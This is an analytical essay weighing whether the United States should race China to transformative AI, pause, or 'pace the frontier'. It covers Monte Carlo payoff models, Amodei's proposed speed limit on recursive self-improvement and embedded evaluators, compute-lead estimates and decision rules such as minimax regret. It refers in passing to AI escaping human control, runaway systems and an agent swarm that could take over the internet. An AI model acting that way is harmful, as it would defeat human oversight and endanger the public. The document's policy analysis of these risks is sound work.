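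Anyone who accepts the danger has to explain why the risk is worth taking, and arguments about this rarely include numbers. One forum writer supplied some using a Monte Carlo model, which draws uncertain quantities at random many thousands of times and averages the results. In the model, the United States can either race China to transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake society, or hold back while China builds it. Extinction has a value of 0, and a future in which an international consortium builds the technology without time pressure has a value of 1.

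*Average inputs to the model*

| Who builds it | Chance of catastrophe | Value if there is no catastrophe | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States, in a race** | 10% | 0.95 | 0.855 |
| **China, in a race** | 20% | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| **China, after the US holds back** | 15% | 0.85 | 0.7225 |
| **International consortium** | 2% | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The United States starts about a year ahead, but the reported averages imply that it wins the race only about 53% of the time. This is because the program draws each country's finishing date separately from a range that spans decades, so a head start of one year hardly matters. The value of racing is then

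*0.53 × 0.855 + 0.47 × 0.64 ≈ 0.75*

against 0.72 for holding back. Racing wins, to the author's own surprise, but not by much.

Racing comes out ahead in this model even though the author values a future under Chinese leadership at 0.80 or 0.85, far above the 30 out of 100 in the four-case table. The result depends mainly on the 15% risk assigned to China building the technology without American competition. The risk in a race, averaged over both possible winners, is about 14.7%, so racing is no more dangerous than restraint in this model, and a mild preference for American leadership is enough to favor it. If China could get its risk down to 11% without the pressure of a race, restraint would come out ahead.

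The author assumed that slowing down would make China only a little safer because alignment might depend more on how hard the problem is than on how much effort people put in. One commenter objected that this assumes the conclusion, since people usually object to races because competitors spend less effort on alignment. The model's risk estimates were meant to represent a typical reader's. The author's own estimates were much higher, at roughly 60% with a race and 45% without. With the author's figures, racing is worth about 0.35 and restraint about 0.47.

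The author also tried a third policy, in which the United States campaigns for an international consortium and China goes ahead alone if the campaign fails. This policy does better than racing if the campaign has more than about a 12% chance of success.

The main objection in the comments is that the model treats China's behavior as almost fixed. When the United States holds back in the model, China takes about four years longer and is somewhat more careful, but it always builds the technology first. One commenter pointed out that countries in a race react to each other, so an American slowdown might well lead to a Chinese one. Another doubted that many supporters of a pause want to let China win, and thought they would be more likely to pause, see whether China cooperated, and resume if it didn't. The author largely conceded the point and admitted not knowing how to model such reactions.

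The omission matters a lot. Suppose going more slowly lowered the risk posed by an American system from 10% to 5%, and the system's value stayed at 0.95. Holding back would then be better than racing if the slower American project had at least an 18% chance of finishing first.

### From "they will build it" to "we must build it first"

In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) describes an argument he often hears: America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but it can't unless China does too, and China won't, so America can't. He notes that people often defend this conclusion just after admitting that they aren't experts on China.

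If China will build superintelligence anyway, American restraint won't prevent it. But that gives America a reason to build it first only if America would build it more safely or use it better.

The simulation assumes both premises, and its result depends on the one about safety. If the American system had the same 20% risk as a Chinese system built in a race, the value of racing would fall to 0.70, below the 0.72 for holding back. The author gave China the higher risk partly because alignment seemed to get less attention there, but also saw reasons China might do better. If Xi Jinping became convinced of the danger, his government could impose strict controls nationwide, whereas in the United States the issue might become partisan.

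The premise about safety also has to hold during a race. An American company that is careful when it has a year to spare may not be careful when a rival is two months behind. American companies might not have to hurry that much. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts American computing power at ten times China's and concludes that the country can adopt safety rules without losing its lead. The lead looks smaller in the models themselves, since Qi cites a Stanford report that puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent. Either way, anyone who argues for racing because Americans are more careful has to explain why the race wouldn't make American companies less careful.

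America may be more likely than China to use superintelligence well, but by less than the contrast between democracy and dictatorship suggests. America has elections and courts that can restrain a government, while China is a one-party state. However, these protections work partly because leaders need other people's cooperation, and obedient AI would reduce that need. The simulation's author estimated a 35% chance that the people in charge of a government-built American system would ignore the public and take power for themselves.

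*‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* questions the value of reaching AGI a year or two before China and then standing by while China catches up. The simulation ends when either country succeeds, so it leaves out this possibility. If China later built its own system, the American one would add to the danger from China's. With independent risks of 10% and 20%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 28%, compared with 15% if only an unhurried China built a system.

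The winner could avoid that only by stopping the loser or protecting everyone from the loser's mistakes. Aschenbrenner hopes that a commanding lead would let the United States offer China a share of the benefits in return for limits on dangerous AI. If China refused, the remaining options would include sabotage and force.

Both would require the lead in AI to give its holder power over a large, nuclear-armed country. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a marginal advantage in frontier models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy, minerals and alliances matter too. If AI becomes powerful enough to make all of those irrelevant, Bauschard asks why we should assume that the United States would still control it.

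## The case for slowing down while staying ahead

Some people who take both dangers seriously think a country that is ahead can avoid both mistakes. It can build AI more slowly than it could, use the extra time for safety work, and still finish before its rival. Aschenbrenner wanted a large lead partly for this reason, but he would build the lead before slowing down. Advocates of pacing think the lead is already large enough and want to slow down now.

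The table below adds pacing to the four cases. Its numbers are as illustrative as the earlier ones.

*Illustrative payoffs with pacing added*

| | Racing | Restraint | Pacing, if it works | Pacing, if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Controllable at racing speed, rival holds off** | 100 | 90 | 98 | 98 |
| **Controllable at racing speed, rival exploits restraint** | 100 | 30 | 98 | 30 |
| **Not controllable at racing speed, rival holds off** | 0 | 90 | 98 | 0 |
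| **Not controllable at racing speed, rival exploits restraint** | 0 | 0 | 98 | 0 |

When pacing works, it causes only a short delay. It fails if the country slows down so much that it loses its lead, or so little that AI still escapes control. Pacing needs a speed that is slow enough to be safe and fast enough to stay ahead, and such a speed may not exist.

Such a speed exists only if the lead is real, the rival can't steal it, and a delay no longer than the lead reduces the risk a lot. In the bottom row, the leader also has to build defenses against its rival's runaway AI.

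### Amodei's two essays

When campaigners called for a pause in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. The models of the day couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, and he compared studying their alignment to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models can do both, and he thinks researchers can learn a great deal from them. If slowing down gave developers even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, and they spent it on alignment, he believes they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

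The same reasoning could justify putting off a slowdown again, since next year's models will be even more informative. But they may be too dangerous to learn from safely. After the attack on Hugging Face, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet.

His September essay proposed three steps. Under one, each frontier company would give outside evaluators, such as the testing organization METR, roughly the access that employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Banking regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in the same way. Without such evaluators, outsiders would have little way of knowing whether a company had slowed down as promised. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting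 for its competitors.

In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. They would need government support, because some of this coordination is legally difficult. In the third step, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance. Amodei doesn't think the steps have to come in strict order.

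In Part 2, published on November 30, 2026, Amodei outlines a possible American law with five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Developers would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. The government could block either activity, or a commercial release, if the danger to the public were unacceptable. The law would be a minimum that states could exceed, and obeying it wouldn't protect a company from being sued, according to passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

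The most novel part is the speed limit, which would require a company that finishes a significantly more capable model to wait before using it to improve future ones. The wait might be 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could make it much longer. Amodei wants to draw a line somewhere between routine uses of AI in research, such as writing code to filter data, and AI that builds its own successor with no human involvement or understanding.

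Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It has also postponed the initial training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy the model. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is moving more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance the frontier to safety work, and that Amodei said no specific incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

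In Part 2 he still calls stopping or pausing AI development both infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. That promise depends on the company recognizing that it is wrong, and a company with a lead and shareholders has reasons to recognize it late. Outside evaluators would help, especially if they could publish their findings.

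### Rivals and the White House

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Elon Musk, whose companies include xAI, responded favorably to the September essay, as Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. Their support matters because the second step can't work without Anthropic's competitors. But until somebody sets a date and a speed, a company gives up little by agreeing that everyone should slow down.

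Karpf accepts that competition between a few unregulated companies is likely to lead to the worst outcomes, but asks why Amodei should be the one to set the pace. When the September essay appeared, Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI and preparing to go public. A leader can gain from a slowdown that keeps everyone in their current positions. Earlier, when Anthropic suggested a global mechanism to slow or pause AI, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think the call was genuine and that Amodei wanted to continue at full speed.

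The details of the plan weaken part of this suspicion. A waiting period that applied only to models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's own version does, would slow the leader most, because a competitor still catching up could use its new models immediately. Amodei is also asking for laws and outside evaluators, which would reduce his own discretion. But heavy testing requirements are easier for a rich company to meet than for a newcomer, and investors didn't treat the November announcement as a sacrifice. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading, as Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*.

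This supports Karpf's view that the industry shouldn't police itself. It doesn't show whether pacing is wise, because a company can profit from a good rule.

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name is misleading because "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety. The companies committed to monitoring their models' capabilities and alignment, giving oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking, and having outsiders evaluate their controls. A committee of each company's board would review progress reports.

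The White House announced no means of enforcing the agreement. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding". He continues to oppose federal legislation. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described the agreement as a start.

The accord is a start on the first of Amodei's steps, since he writes that it advocates something similar to embedded evaluators. It has much less to do with pacing, since a company could keep every commitment in it while building AI as fast as possible. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

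### Whether the United States can afford it

The research organization Forethought published the most detailed argument that the United States could pace AI development without losing its lead. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, assumes that pacing is good for safety and examines only national security. One form of pacing he considers is a cap on the computing power that companies spend on research, while they continue to sell and use AI. He was initially unsure whether the country could do this without endangering its security, and concluded that it probably could.

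His main reason is that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. The U.S. lead in research is only a few months, but he thinks its lead in computing power is worth several years. Slowing research by a few months would use up much of the research lead but very little of the computing lead.

Computing power makes research faster because companies can run more experiments at once and employ more AI researchers. The gain is less than proportional, since some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that one leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart and that this could make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their AI were equally capable. These figures are close to a square-root rule:

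*relative research speed ≈ √(relative computing power), so √3.5 ≈ 1.9*

Under this rule, the American company could match the Chinese company's speed with 29% of its own computing power. If it used twice as much computing power for research as the Chinese company, it would work about 1.4 times as fast, using 57% of its total and leaving 43% for safety and security. It could also regain a lead after using it up. If it began six months ahead, did only safety work until the Chinese company drew level, and then resumed at full speed, it would make 11.4 months' worth of Chinese progress in the next six months. That would give it a new lead of 5.4 months.

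This calculation fits Amodei's waiting period fairly well. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, American researchers would work with slightly older models than they could have used, perhaps no better than China's newest. Parrack's 1.9 applies to that situation.

Slower research might not delay the United States much, because accidents also cause delays. According to Parrack, failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release have set OpenAI back weeks to months. If rushing made a company 10% faster, it would gain about five weeks in a year, and a single six-week shutdown would wipe out that gain.

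This part of the argument has two problems. Companies already lose money when a release fails, so if a steadier pace were quicker, they would have a strong reason to adopt it without a law. Those that still rush may be misjudging the risk, or they may know that rushing usually works out better for them. And if a steadier pace didn't slow development at all, dangerous capabilities would arrive just as soon, so Amodei wouldn't get his extra year. People could still use the time better, with planned checks instead of emergency shutdowns, but the claim that a steadier pace loses no speed and the claim that it gains a lot of time can't both be entirely right.

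The American lead in computing power would also help if China caught up in research. Parrack argues that the United States could still run about nine times as many AI workers as China in its economy and armed forces, enough to assign several AI defenders to every Chinese attacker. If China put half its computing power into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much left for other uses as China, or (9 − 0.5) / 0.5. That assumes a single American research effort. If four American companies each matched China's, the ratio would be 14.

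Parrack considers three ways the advantage could fail. One is that China might pool its computing power while American companies keep theirs separate. This is less worrying given his estimate that each leading American company could match half of China's total with a small fraction of its own.

A failure of export controls on chips would be more serious. If China tripled its computing power during an American slowdown while the American total stayed the same, an American company's advantage in computing power over its Chinese counterpart would fall from 3.5 times to about 1.2 times, and its advantage in speed from 1.9 times to about 1.1 times. Pacing therefore depends on denying chips to China throughout, which is why Amodei wants to maintain export controls while seeking China's cooperation. These two aims may conflict, because a Chinese government cut off from chips has less reason to trust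 an American offer to slow down together.

The United States might also lose its lead by misjudging how far China had come, especially if China kept its best systems secret. A cap on research is easier to reverse than most forms of restraint, because the chips would still be running and companies could quickly return them to research. But reversing it would help less if China's AI systems had already begun improving themselves rapidly, since having nine times as many AI workers might not make up for China's being much more capable.

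The lead is also worth little if China can steal it. Parrack, like Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, doubts that the companies can keep out a determined state, but he sees this as a reason to pace, because slowing down would give them time to improve their security. The companies might not use the time that way, though, and then the United States would have given up speed to protect a lead that China could still steal. Better security would help under any policy, and a government that wanted to pace should probably insist on it before slowing down.

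Ordinary safety rules would use up even less of the lead. If they took 1% of American computing power, the tenfold advantage that Scott Alexander cites in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* would fall only to 9.9-fold. This argument is convincing for testing and reporting, which take staff and computing power, but less so for a waiting period, which takes time.

Leavy's complaint that Amodei's plan is a gift to China has less force against a cap on research. American companies could keep selling their existing models abroad, and the cap wouldn't reduce the computing power available to serve customers. But the cap wouldn't address Leavy's concern about open-weight models.

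Bauschard doubts that a marginal lead in frontier models would bring military dominance. If a few months' lead is worth little, the United States would lose little by giving some of it up, which favors pacing. But it also becomes harder to explain why the country must stay ahead at all, and a longer halt becomes more attractive. Parrack partly answers this, because he values the quantity of AI the United States can run more than its few months' lead in research. That advantage would survive a slowdown in research, but it would shrink if China obtained more chips.

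### What a modest delay would buy

It is harder to tell whether a delay short enough to keep the United States ahead would make AI much safer. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometers an hour in thick fog. He argues that slowing to 50 doesn't remove the danger if the driver has no idea where the edge is, and that the only sensible thing to do is stop. After reading Part 2, he decided that Amodei was proposing to slow only to 85, not 50.

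The comparison to driving toward an edge in fog assumes that the danger stays at a fixed level of capability and that developers never get better at seeing where it lies. Amodei thinks researchers can learn from today's models, which would help them see danger further ahead as they went. In Carlsmith's model, safety research also raises the level of capability that developers can handle. Slow development is then safe as long as that level rises faster than capability does. Häggström can reply that nobody knows whether it does, and that developers who aren't sure should still stop.

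He also estimates how much time Anthropic's 14-day wait would add. If Claude were six generations from the point of no return, which he considers optimistic, and nothing useful happened during each wait, the total would be 6 × 14 = 84 days. By the same calculation, the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require would add 360 to 540 days, roughly the low end of his hoped-for year or two.

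A more detailed model gives much smaller numbers. Writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. These are medians from wide ranges, based on the generous assumptions that the rule began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement. The 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout, would delay the two milestones by about 2 and 4 weeks, respectively.

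The difference from Häggström's method probably comes mostly from his assumption that progress stops during the wait. A company that can't yet use its newest model for research can still use the previous one, along with its human researchers. A longer wait would help, and so would limiting the computing power used for research in the meantime. Lifland has more confidence in such limits than in Amodei's preferred approach of blocking models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

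Lifland estimates that postponing the training run by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by even less, only 2 or 3 days, though he thinks the model behind the estimate slightly understates the delay. Anthropic's research continues in the meantime, so the later run can use better methods. Six weeks may well be very substantial for a company's revenue, as Amodei says, and still give the world almost no extra time. How Anthropic uses those weeks could matter more, particularly if it makes its model weights harder to steal.

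These numbers are a serious problem for Amodei, because he justifies pacing by what researchers could do with an extra year or two. The measures he has adopted would give them weeks, and the rule he proposes, months. His plan could provide the extra year or two if the agency lengthened the wait, or if companies and governments agreed on further limits. That requires Congress to act, and the dangerous swarm he described in September might arrive before it does.

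His most plausible defense is that a company acting alone can't delay AI by much, since its competitors will carry on. Anthropic can still show that a waiting period is workable, which might make it easier to require of everyone. Häggström finds this defense unacceptable and wants the companies to stop unilaterally. He argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay doing so, whatever competitors do. Alexander has argued against stopping unilaterally. If a company's withdrawal merely gave the lead to a less careful one, stopping could make the outcome worse, though the duty Häggström describes doesn't depend on good consequences.

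Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, but he objects to how Anthropic combines caution with leadership. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be the most responsible, and he admits that being ahead gives Anthropic more influence but also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz thinks even Anthropic's standards are woefully inadequate. If he is right, competitors who copy Anthropic's safety practices gain too little protection to make up for the faster race.

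How much this matters depends on how long alignment will take. If it needs six more months of careful work, the United States could do it and stay ahead, but if it needs ten years, a lead of a few months will not be enough, and pacing only delays the same disaster a little. Lifland believes that many years of slowdown are necessary to make the risk very small and that only an agreement with China could provide them. Amodei says little about international coordination in Part 2 and seems more confident that good choices at home can achieve most of what is needed.

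Lifland would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to buy time and partly to convince China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume development as slowly as the United States could without losing, which is also a form of pacing. Much of his disagreement with Amodei is about whether to pause before negotiating. Pausing first would make the offer more credible, but it would use up some of the lead that the United States would need for pacing if the talks failed.

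## How the verdict depends on the decision rule

People who agree on the value of every outcome can still disagree about whether to race, because there is more than one reasonable rule for choosing under uncertainty. A government can weigh each outcome by its probability, guard against the worst outcome, or avoid the policy that could be the bigger mistake. With the illustrative payoffs from the four-case table, these rules sometimes lead to different policies, and fairly small changes to the numbers can reverse the result under each rule.

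### Expected value

The oldest approach is to maximize expected value. A government weights each policy's possible payoffs by their probabilities, adds them up, and picks the policy with the highest total. People have recommended this since at least the late 1700s, according to the economist Manski (2026) in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*. Comparing expected regrets, as in the earlier examples, gives the same answer with less arithmetic because most of the regrets in the table are zero.

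Suppose two advisers accept all the payoffs but give different odds.

*Two sets of odds for the four cases*

| | Regret of racing | Regret of restraint | Odds if the adviser mainly fears the rival | Odds if the adviser mainly fears losing control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Controllable at racing speed, rival holds off** | 0 | 10 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| **Controllable at racing speed, rival exploits restraint** | 0 | 70 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
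| **Not controllable at racing speed, rival holds off** | 90 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| **Not controllable at racing speed, rival exploits restraint** | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If p₁ to p₄ are the probabilities of the four cases from top to bottom, racing has the higher expected value when

*10p₁ + 70p₂ > 90p₃*

The left side is 25 and the right side is 18 for the adviser who mainly fears the rival, so the country should race. For the adviser who mainly fears losing control, they are 18 and 27, so it should hold back. The two disagree about only ten percentage points of probability, and nobody can estimate the odds of a runaway AI or a rival's lasting dominance that precisely.

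The probability that AI is uncontrollable and the rival races anyway, p₄, doesn't appear in the formula, because neither policy would help in that case. A pessimist who puts p₄ at 80% still has to decide based on the other 20%, which could favor either policy. The case for restraint therefore depends on how much restraint would reduce the chance of doom, not just on how high that chance is.

The government has no policy that does better on both advisers' odds. *From cluelessness to clarity with a different question* describes a similar deadlock over pausing AI. Anthony DiGiovanni argues there that we have no justified reason to prefer either option.

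A government that has to choose anyway could judge each policy by the least favorable odds it takes seriously. *Econometrics for Decision Making* (Manski 2019) describes this as one of the hybrid rules for people who can narrow the probabilities to a range. Racing has an expected payoff of 70 under the odds of the adviser who mainly fears the rival and 60 under the other adviser's. Restraint has 63 under the first adviser's odds and 69 under the second's. Restraint's worst expected payoff is 3 points higher than racing's, so the government holds back. But this result depends on whom the government consults. If it also consulted someone even more worried about the rival, who gave odds of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, restraint's worst expected payoff would drop to 57 and the government would race.

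### Choosing without probabilities

Maximin and minimax regret require no probabilities. The statistician Abraham Wald developed maximin in work that culminated in a 1950 book, and Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951. Manski recounts that Savage considered maximin "ultrapessimistic".

Maximin and minimax regret can favor different policies. Suppose one policy scores 100 in nine of ten cases and 0 in the tenth, while a second scores 1 in every case. Maximin picks the second because its worst score is 1 rather than 0. Minimax regret picks the first because its largest regret is 1, compared with 99 for the second.

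Savage later lost faith in minimax rules, and his *Foundations of Statistics* (1972) lists them among several "ill-founded" statistical devices. He was also the first to give axioms under which a rational person acts as if maximizing expected utility, according to *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022). But someone can satisfy those axioms with almost any probabilities, so the axioms don't provide the good ones that a government deciding about AI lacks.

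Manski therefore still sees a use for minimax regret when decision makers can list the possibilities but can't credibly say how likely each one is. In 2021 he and two colleagues applied it to climate policy. Nobody can show which of the dozens of climate models is best, so the three treated each model as possibly correct instead of averaging the forecasts. The four-case table treats the disagreement about AI in much the same way.

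Maximin can't separate racing from restraint in that table, because both have a worst payoff of 0. Restraint scores 0 only when AI is uncontrollable and the rival races anyway. If holding back delayed the disaster by even a year in that case, restraint's worst payoff would rise above 0 and maximin would favor it. Racing's worst payoff would stay at 0, because racing to build uncontrollable AI ends in disaster even if the rival holds back. Maximin is hard to take seriously when one extra year before a catastrophe can outweigh everything that happens in the other cases. It would favor racing only if life under the rival were worse than a permanent loss of control.

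Minimax regret picks restraint, whose largest regret is 70, against 90 for racing. As noted earlier, this reverses if a rival's victory is worth less than 10. It can also reverse if restraint leads to a worse future than the table assumes. Let *x* again be the value of the rival's victory, and let *v* be the payoff of restraint when AI is uncontrollable at racing speed and the rival holds off. Restraint's largest regret is then 100 − *x* and racing's is *v*, so the rule picks racing when

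*x + v < 100*

With the original payoffs of 30 and 90, the sum is 120 and the rule favors restraint. But if superintelligence could never be made safe, the halt would be permanent and *v* would fall to 60, the value used earlier. The sum would then be 90, and the rule would favor racing.

This result is odd because learning that superintelligence can never be safe ought to make people less willing to race toward it. Minimax regret tends to do the opposite because a permanent halt is worth less than a temporary one, so racing destroys less value. The rule then compares this smaller loss with a loss of 70 in a world where AI was controllable all along. Someone who had learned that superintelligence can never be safe would rule out that world, and minimax regret would again favor restraint.

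### Precaution against two disasters

Maximin also serves as a version of the precautionary principle, which says that people should act against a serious threat without waiting for proof. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* gives two possible grounds for this pessimism. One is that people who can't assign sharp probabilities should act as if the probabilities were unfavorable. The other is that worse scenarios deserve more attention in any case. The first is more relevant here because so little is known about the odds.

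The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a limited form of the principle in 2006, using conditions from John Rawls. Gardiner thinks maximin is reasonable when people have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains above the minimum they can guarantee themselves, and face unacceptable outcomes if they choose differently. He adds that the threats must be realistic.

AI policy meets some of these conditions. There are no reliable probabilities, and both a permanent loss of control and a permanent dictatorship would be unacceptable. But a country cannot guarantee itself an acceptable minimum. Racing might end in a loss of control, and so might restraint if the rival carries on. Even if AI proved controllable, restraint might leave the country under the rival's dominance. A government that rejected any policy that could end in disaster would have to reject both racing and restraint. The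 philosopher Neil Manson raised a general version of this problem in 2002, pointing out that precautions can themselves lead to catastrophe.

Gardiner's conditions fit much better if the rival is certain to hold back. Restraint then guarantees a payoff of 90, a successful race would add only 10, and a failed one would lose everything. An agreement that reliably held the rival back would therefore give the country a strong precautionary reason to hold back too.

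Much of the dispute is about which threats are realistic. According to the philosopher Jeroen Hopster, everyone who writes on the precautionary principle seems to agree that it covers only realistic threats. People who appeal to precaution have usually already decided whether to dismiss loss of control or the risk that a rival will exploit a halt. If loss of control is far-fetched, as President Trump suggests, racing has a worst payoff of 100 and restraint has one of 30, so maximin favors racing. If a rival exploiting a halt is far-fetched, racing's worst payoff is 0 and restraint's is 90, so maximin favors restraint.

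*There is no core to precaution* disputes Gardiner's whole approach, arguing that no single decision rule can capture precaution and that a handful of practices from navigation match our intuitions better. If so, precaution might have less to do with choosing between racing and restraint than with how carefully a country proceeds and how often it reassesses its situation.

### The argument that nobody can rationally pause

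*Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, an essay posted in 2026, uses minimax regret to argue for racing. Its author accepts that a hiker unsure whether a slope will avalanche should wait, but thinks that uncertainty about AI is a reason to race. The author argues that no rational country could choose to pause, however dangerous it thought superintelligence was. In Gardiner's terms, the hiker who waits has an acceptable minimum, because nobody else gains power over the hiker by crossing first.

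The argument uses five quantities:

- the probability that a rival secretly breaks the pause
- the probability that the rival then succeeds, by crossing a threshold beyond which its lead keeps growing and others give up
- the value of being the only country with superintelligence, which is astronomically large but finite
- the loss from sanctions or military strikes if other countries catch the one that breaks the pause
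- the value of the status quo

The author assumes that nobody can rule out secret defection or its success, and that sole possession of superintelligence is worth more than either the status quo or avoiding punishment. The probabilities can lie anywhere within ranges that no government can narrow. This claim draws on the author's earlier *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, which argues that a personal estimate of the chance of doom is a different kind of probability from the chance that a bridge will fail.

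If a country pauses, its worst regret comes when a rival breaks the pause, crosses the threshold and permanently subordinates everyone else. If the country breaks the pause itself, its worst regret comes when others catch and punish it. The author considers punishment a far smaller loss than permanent subordination, so under minimax regret, every country should break the pause.

The author concludes from this that pausing is a "robustly dominated strategy". One option dominates another if it does at least as well in every case and better in at least one. Manski notes that decision theorists agree nobody should choose a dominated option, and that the hard part is choosing among the options that remain. Even in the author's own model, breaking the pause doesn't dominate keeping it, because a country that gets caught and punished would have done better to keep it. The essay shows at most that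 minimax regret ranks pausing lower, and someone who uses a different rule can rationally reject that ranking.

The author also promises to show that pausing is the worse choice even if countries could verify a pause. But reliable verification would rule out the secret defection that produces the large regret.

The model's most serious problem is that it leaves out the possibility that a country breaks the pause, builds superintelligence and loses control of it. Punishment is the only harm that defecting can bring in the model, so a country that defects and escapes punishment always gains. If we remove the same possibility from the four-case table and assign a regret of 20 to being caught, racing's largest regret is 20 and restraint's is 70, so racing is much the better choice by this measure. When we restore the missing case, racing's largest regret rises to 90 and restraint becomes the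 better choice.

Restoring it wouldn't always reverse the result. If a pause could only prolong the status quo, and the status quo were worth far less than superintelligence, losing that would cause less regret than letting a rival win. This is the permanent halt again, in which *x* + *v* falls below 100. The essay's argument therefore depends on the assumption that a pause leads to nothing better than the status quo. One commenter disputed this assumption, writing that a pause gives people time to manage the technical and social problems, which improves the chance that humanity gains anything when somebody finally builds the technology.

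The commenter also pointed out that AI systems might be the only winners, in which case a country that defects loses too. The author replied that the model does assume a positive value for the winner, and that with a risk of devastation this value becomes "a lottery rather than a clear reward". But a government can't put a single value on a lottery without knowing the odds, and the author argues for minimax regret precisely because the government can't know them. The odds could therefore be terrible, which returns racing's regret to 90.

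The author also replied that, during a pause, outsiders couldn't tell whether a rival was using its computers for alignment research or to cheat. Even if the danger did decline, people would still disagree about whether it had, because the same data can look like evidence of alignment or of misalignment. And the countries most likely to cheat would be the reckless ones. These are good reasons to doubt that a pause would hold or achieve much. But the point about recklessness also weakens the case for racing. A reckless country is likely to lose control of what it builds, and beating it to superintelligence helps only if the faster country keeps control of its own system.

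The essay also concedes in a footnote that its assumption about punishment would be open to dispute if the punishment were nuclear war. This is a large concession because some supporters of a halt accept that governments might have to use force to uphold it, and among nuclear powers, being caught could then be as bad as losing the race.

### What pacing does to the comparison

A country could also choose pacing instead of racing or restraint. The payoffs given earlier for pacing cover only complete success and complete failure, but it might also work in part. Suppose a country that paces loses a little time and influence if AI is controllable, prevents many of the disasters if it isn't, and gains some defense against a rival's runaway AI.

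*Illustrative regrets with pacing as a third option*

| | Payoff of pacing | Regret of racing | Regret of restraint | Regret of pacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Controllable at racing speed, rival holds off** | 95 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| **Controllable at racing speed, rival exploits restraint** | 80 | 0 | 70 | 20 |
| **Not controllable at racing speed, rival holds off** | 60 | 90 | 0 | 30 |
| **Not controllable at racing speed, rival exploits restraint** | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
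| **Largest regret** | | 90 | 70 | 30 |

Pacing is the best choice under minimax regret by a comfortable margin, because its results are never far from those of the best policy. This holds even though pacing is itself the best policy only when AI is uncontrollable and the rival exploits restraint.

The result depends mostly on the value of 60 for how much a slower pace would help if racing speed were fatal and the rival held off. If that value were only 10, pacing's largest regret would be 80 and restraint would win. The break-even point is 20. Häggström, who thinks Amodei's plan barely slows development, would presumably choose a number close to 0. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two of alignment research, which would justify a much higher one.

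*What each rule recommends*

| | Racing or restraint only | Pacing worth 60 if AI is uncontrollable and the rival holds off | Pacing worth 10 in that case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expected value, adviser who mainly fears the rival** | Racing | Pacing | Racing |
| **Expected value, adviser who mainly fears losing control** | Restraint | Pacing | Restraint |
| **Maximin** | Tie | Pacing | Pacing |
| **Minimax regret** | Restraint | Pacing | Restraint |

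If pacing works reasonably well, both advisers would choose it, so their disagreement about the odds matters only if it works badly. In that case, pacing is still the maximin choice, but only because a worst payoff of 10 is better than 0.

Compromises do well under minimax regret because they limit the harm from choosing wrongly in either direction. Manski considers a planner who doesn't know which of two treatments is better but can split the patients between them. The minimax-regret choice is to give each treatment to some of the patients. If a country could divide its effort between racing and restraint in the same way, and the payoffs changed in proportion, the minimax-regret choice would be about 44% racing (70 / (70 + 90)), and the largest regret would be about 39.

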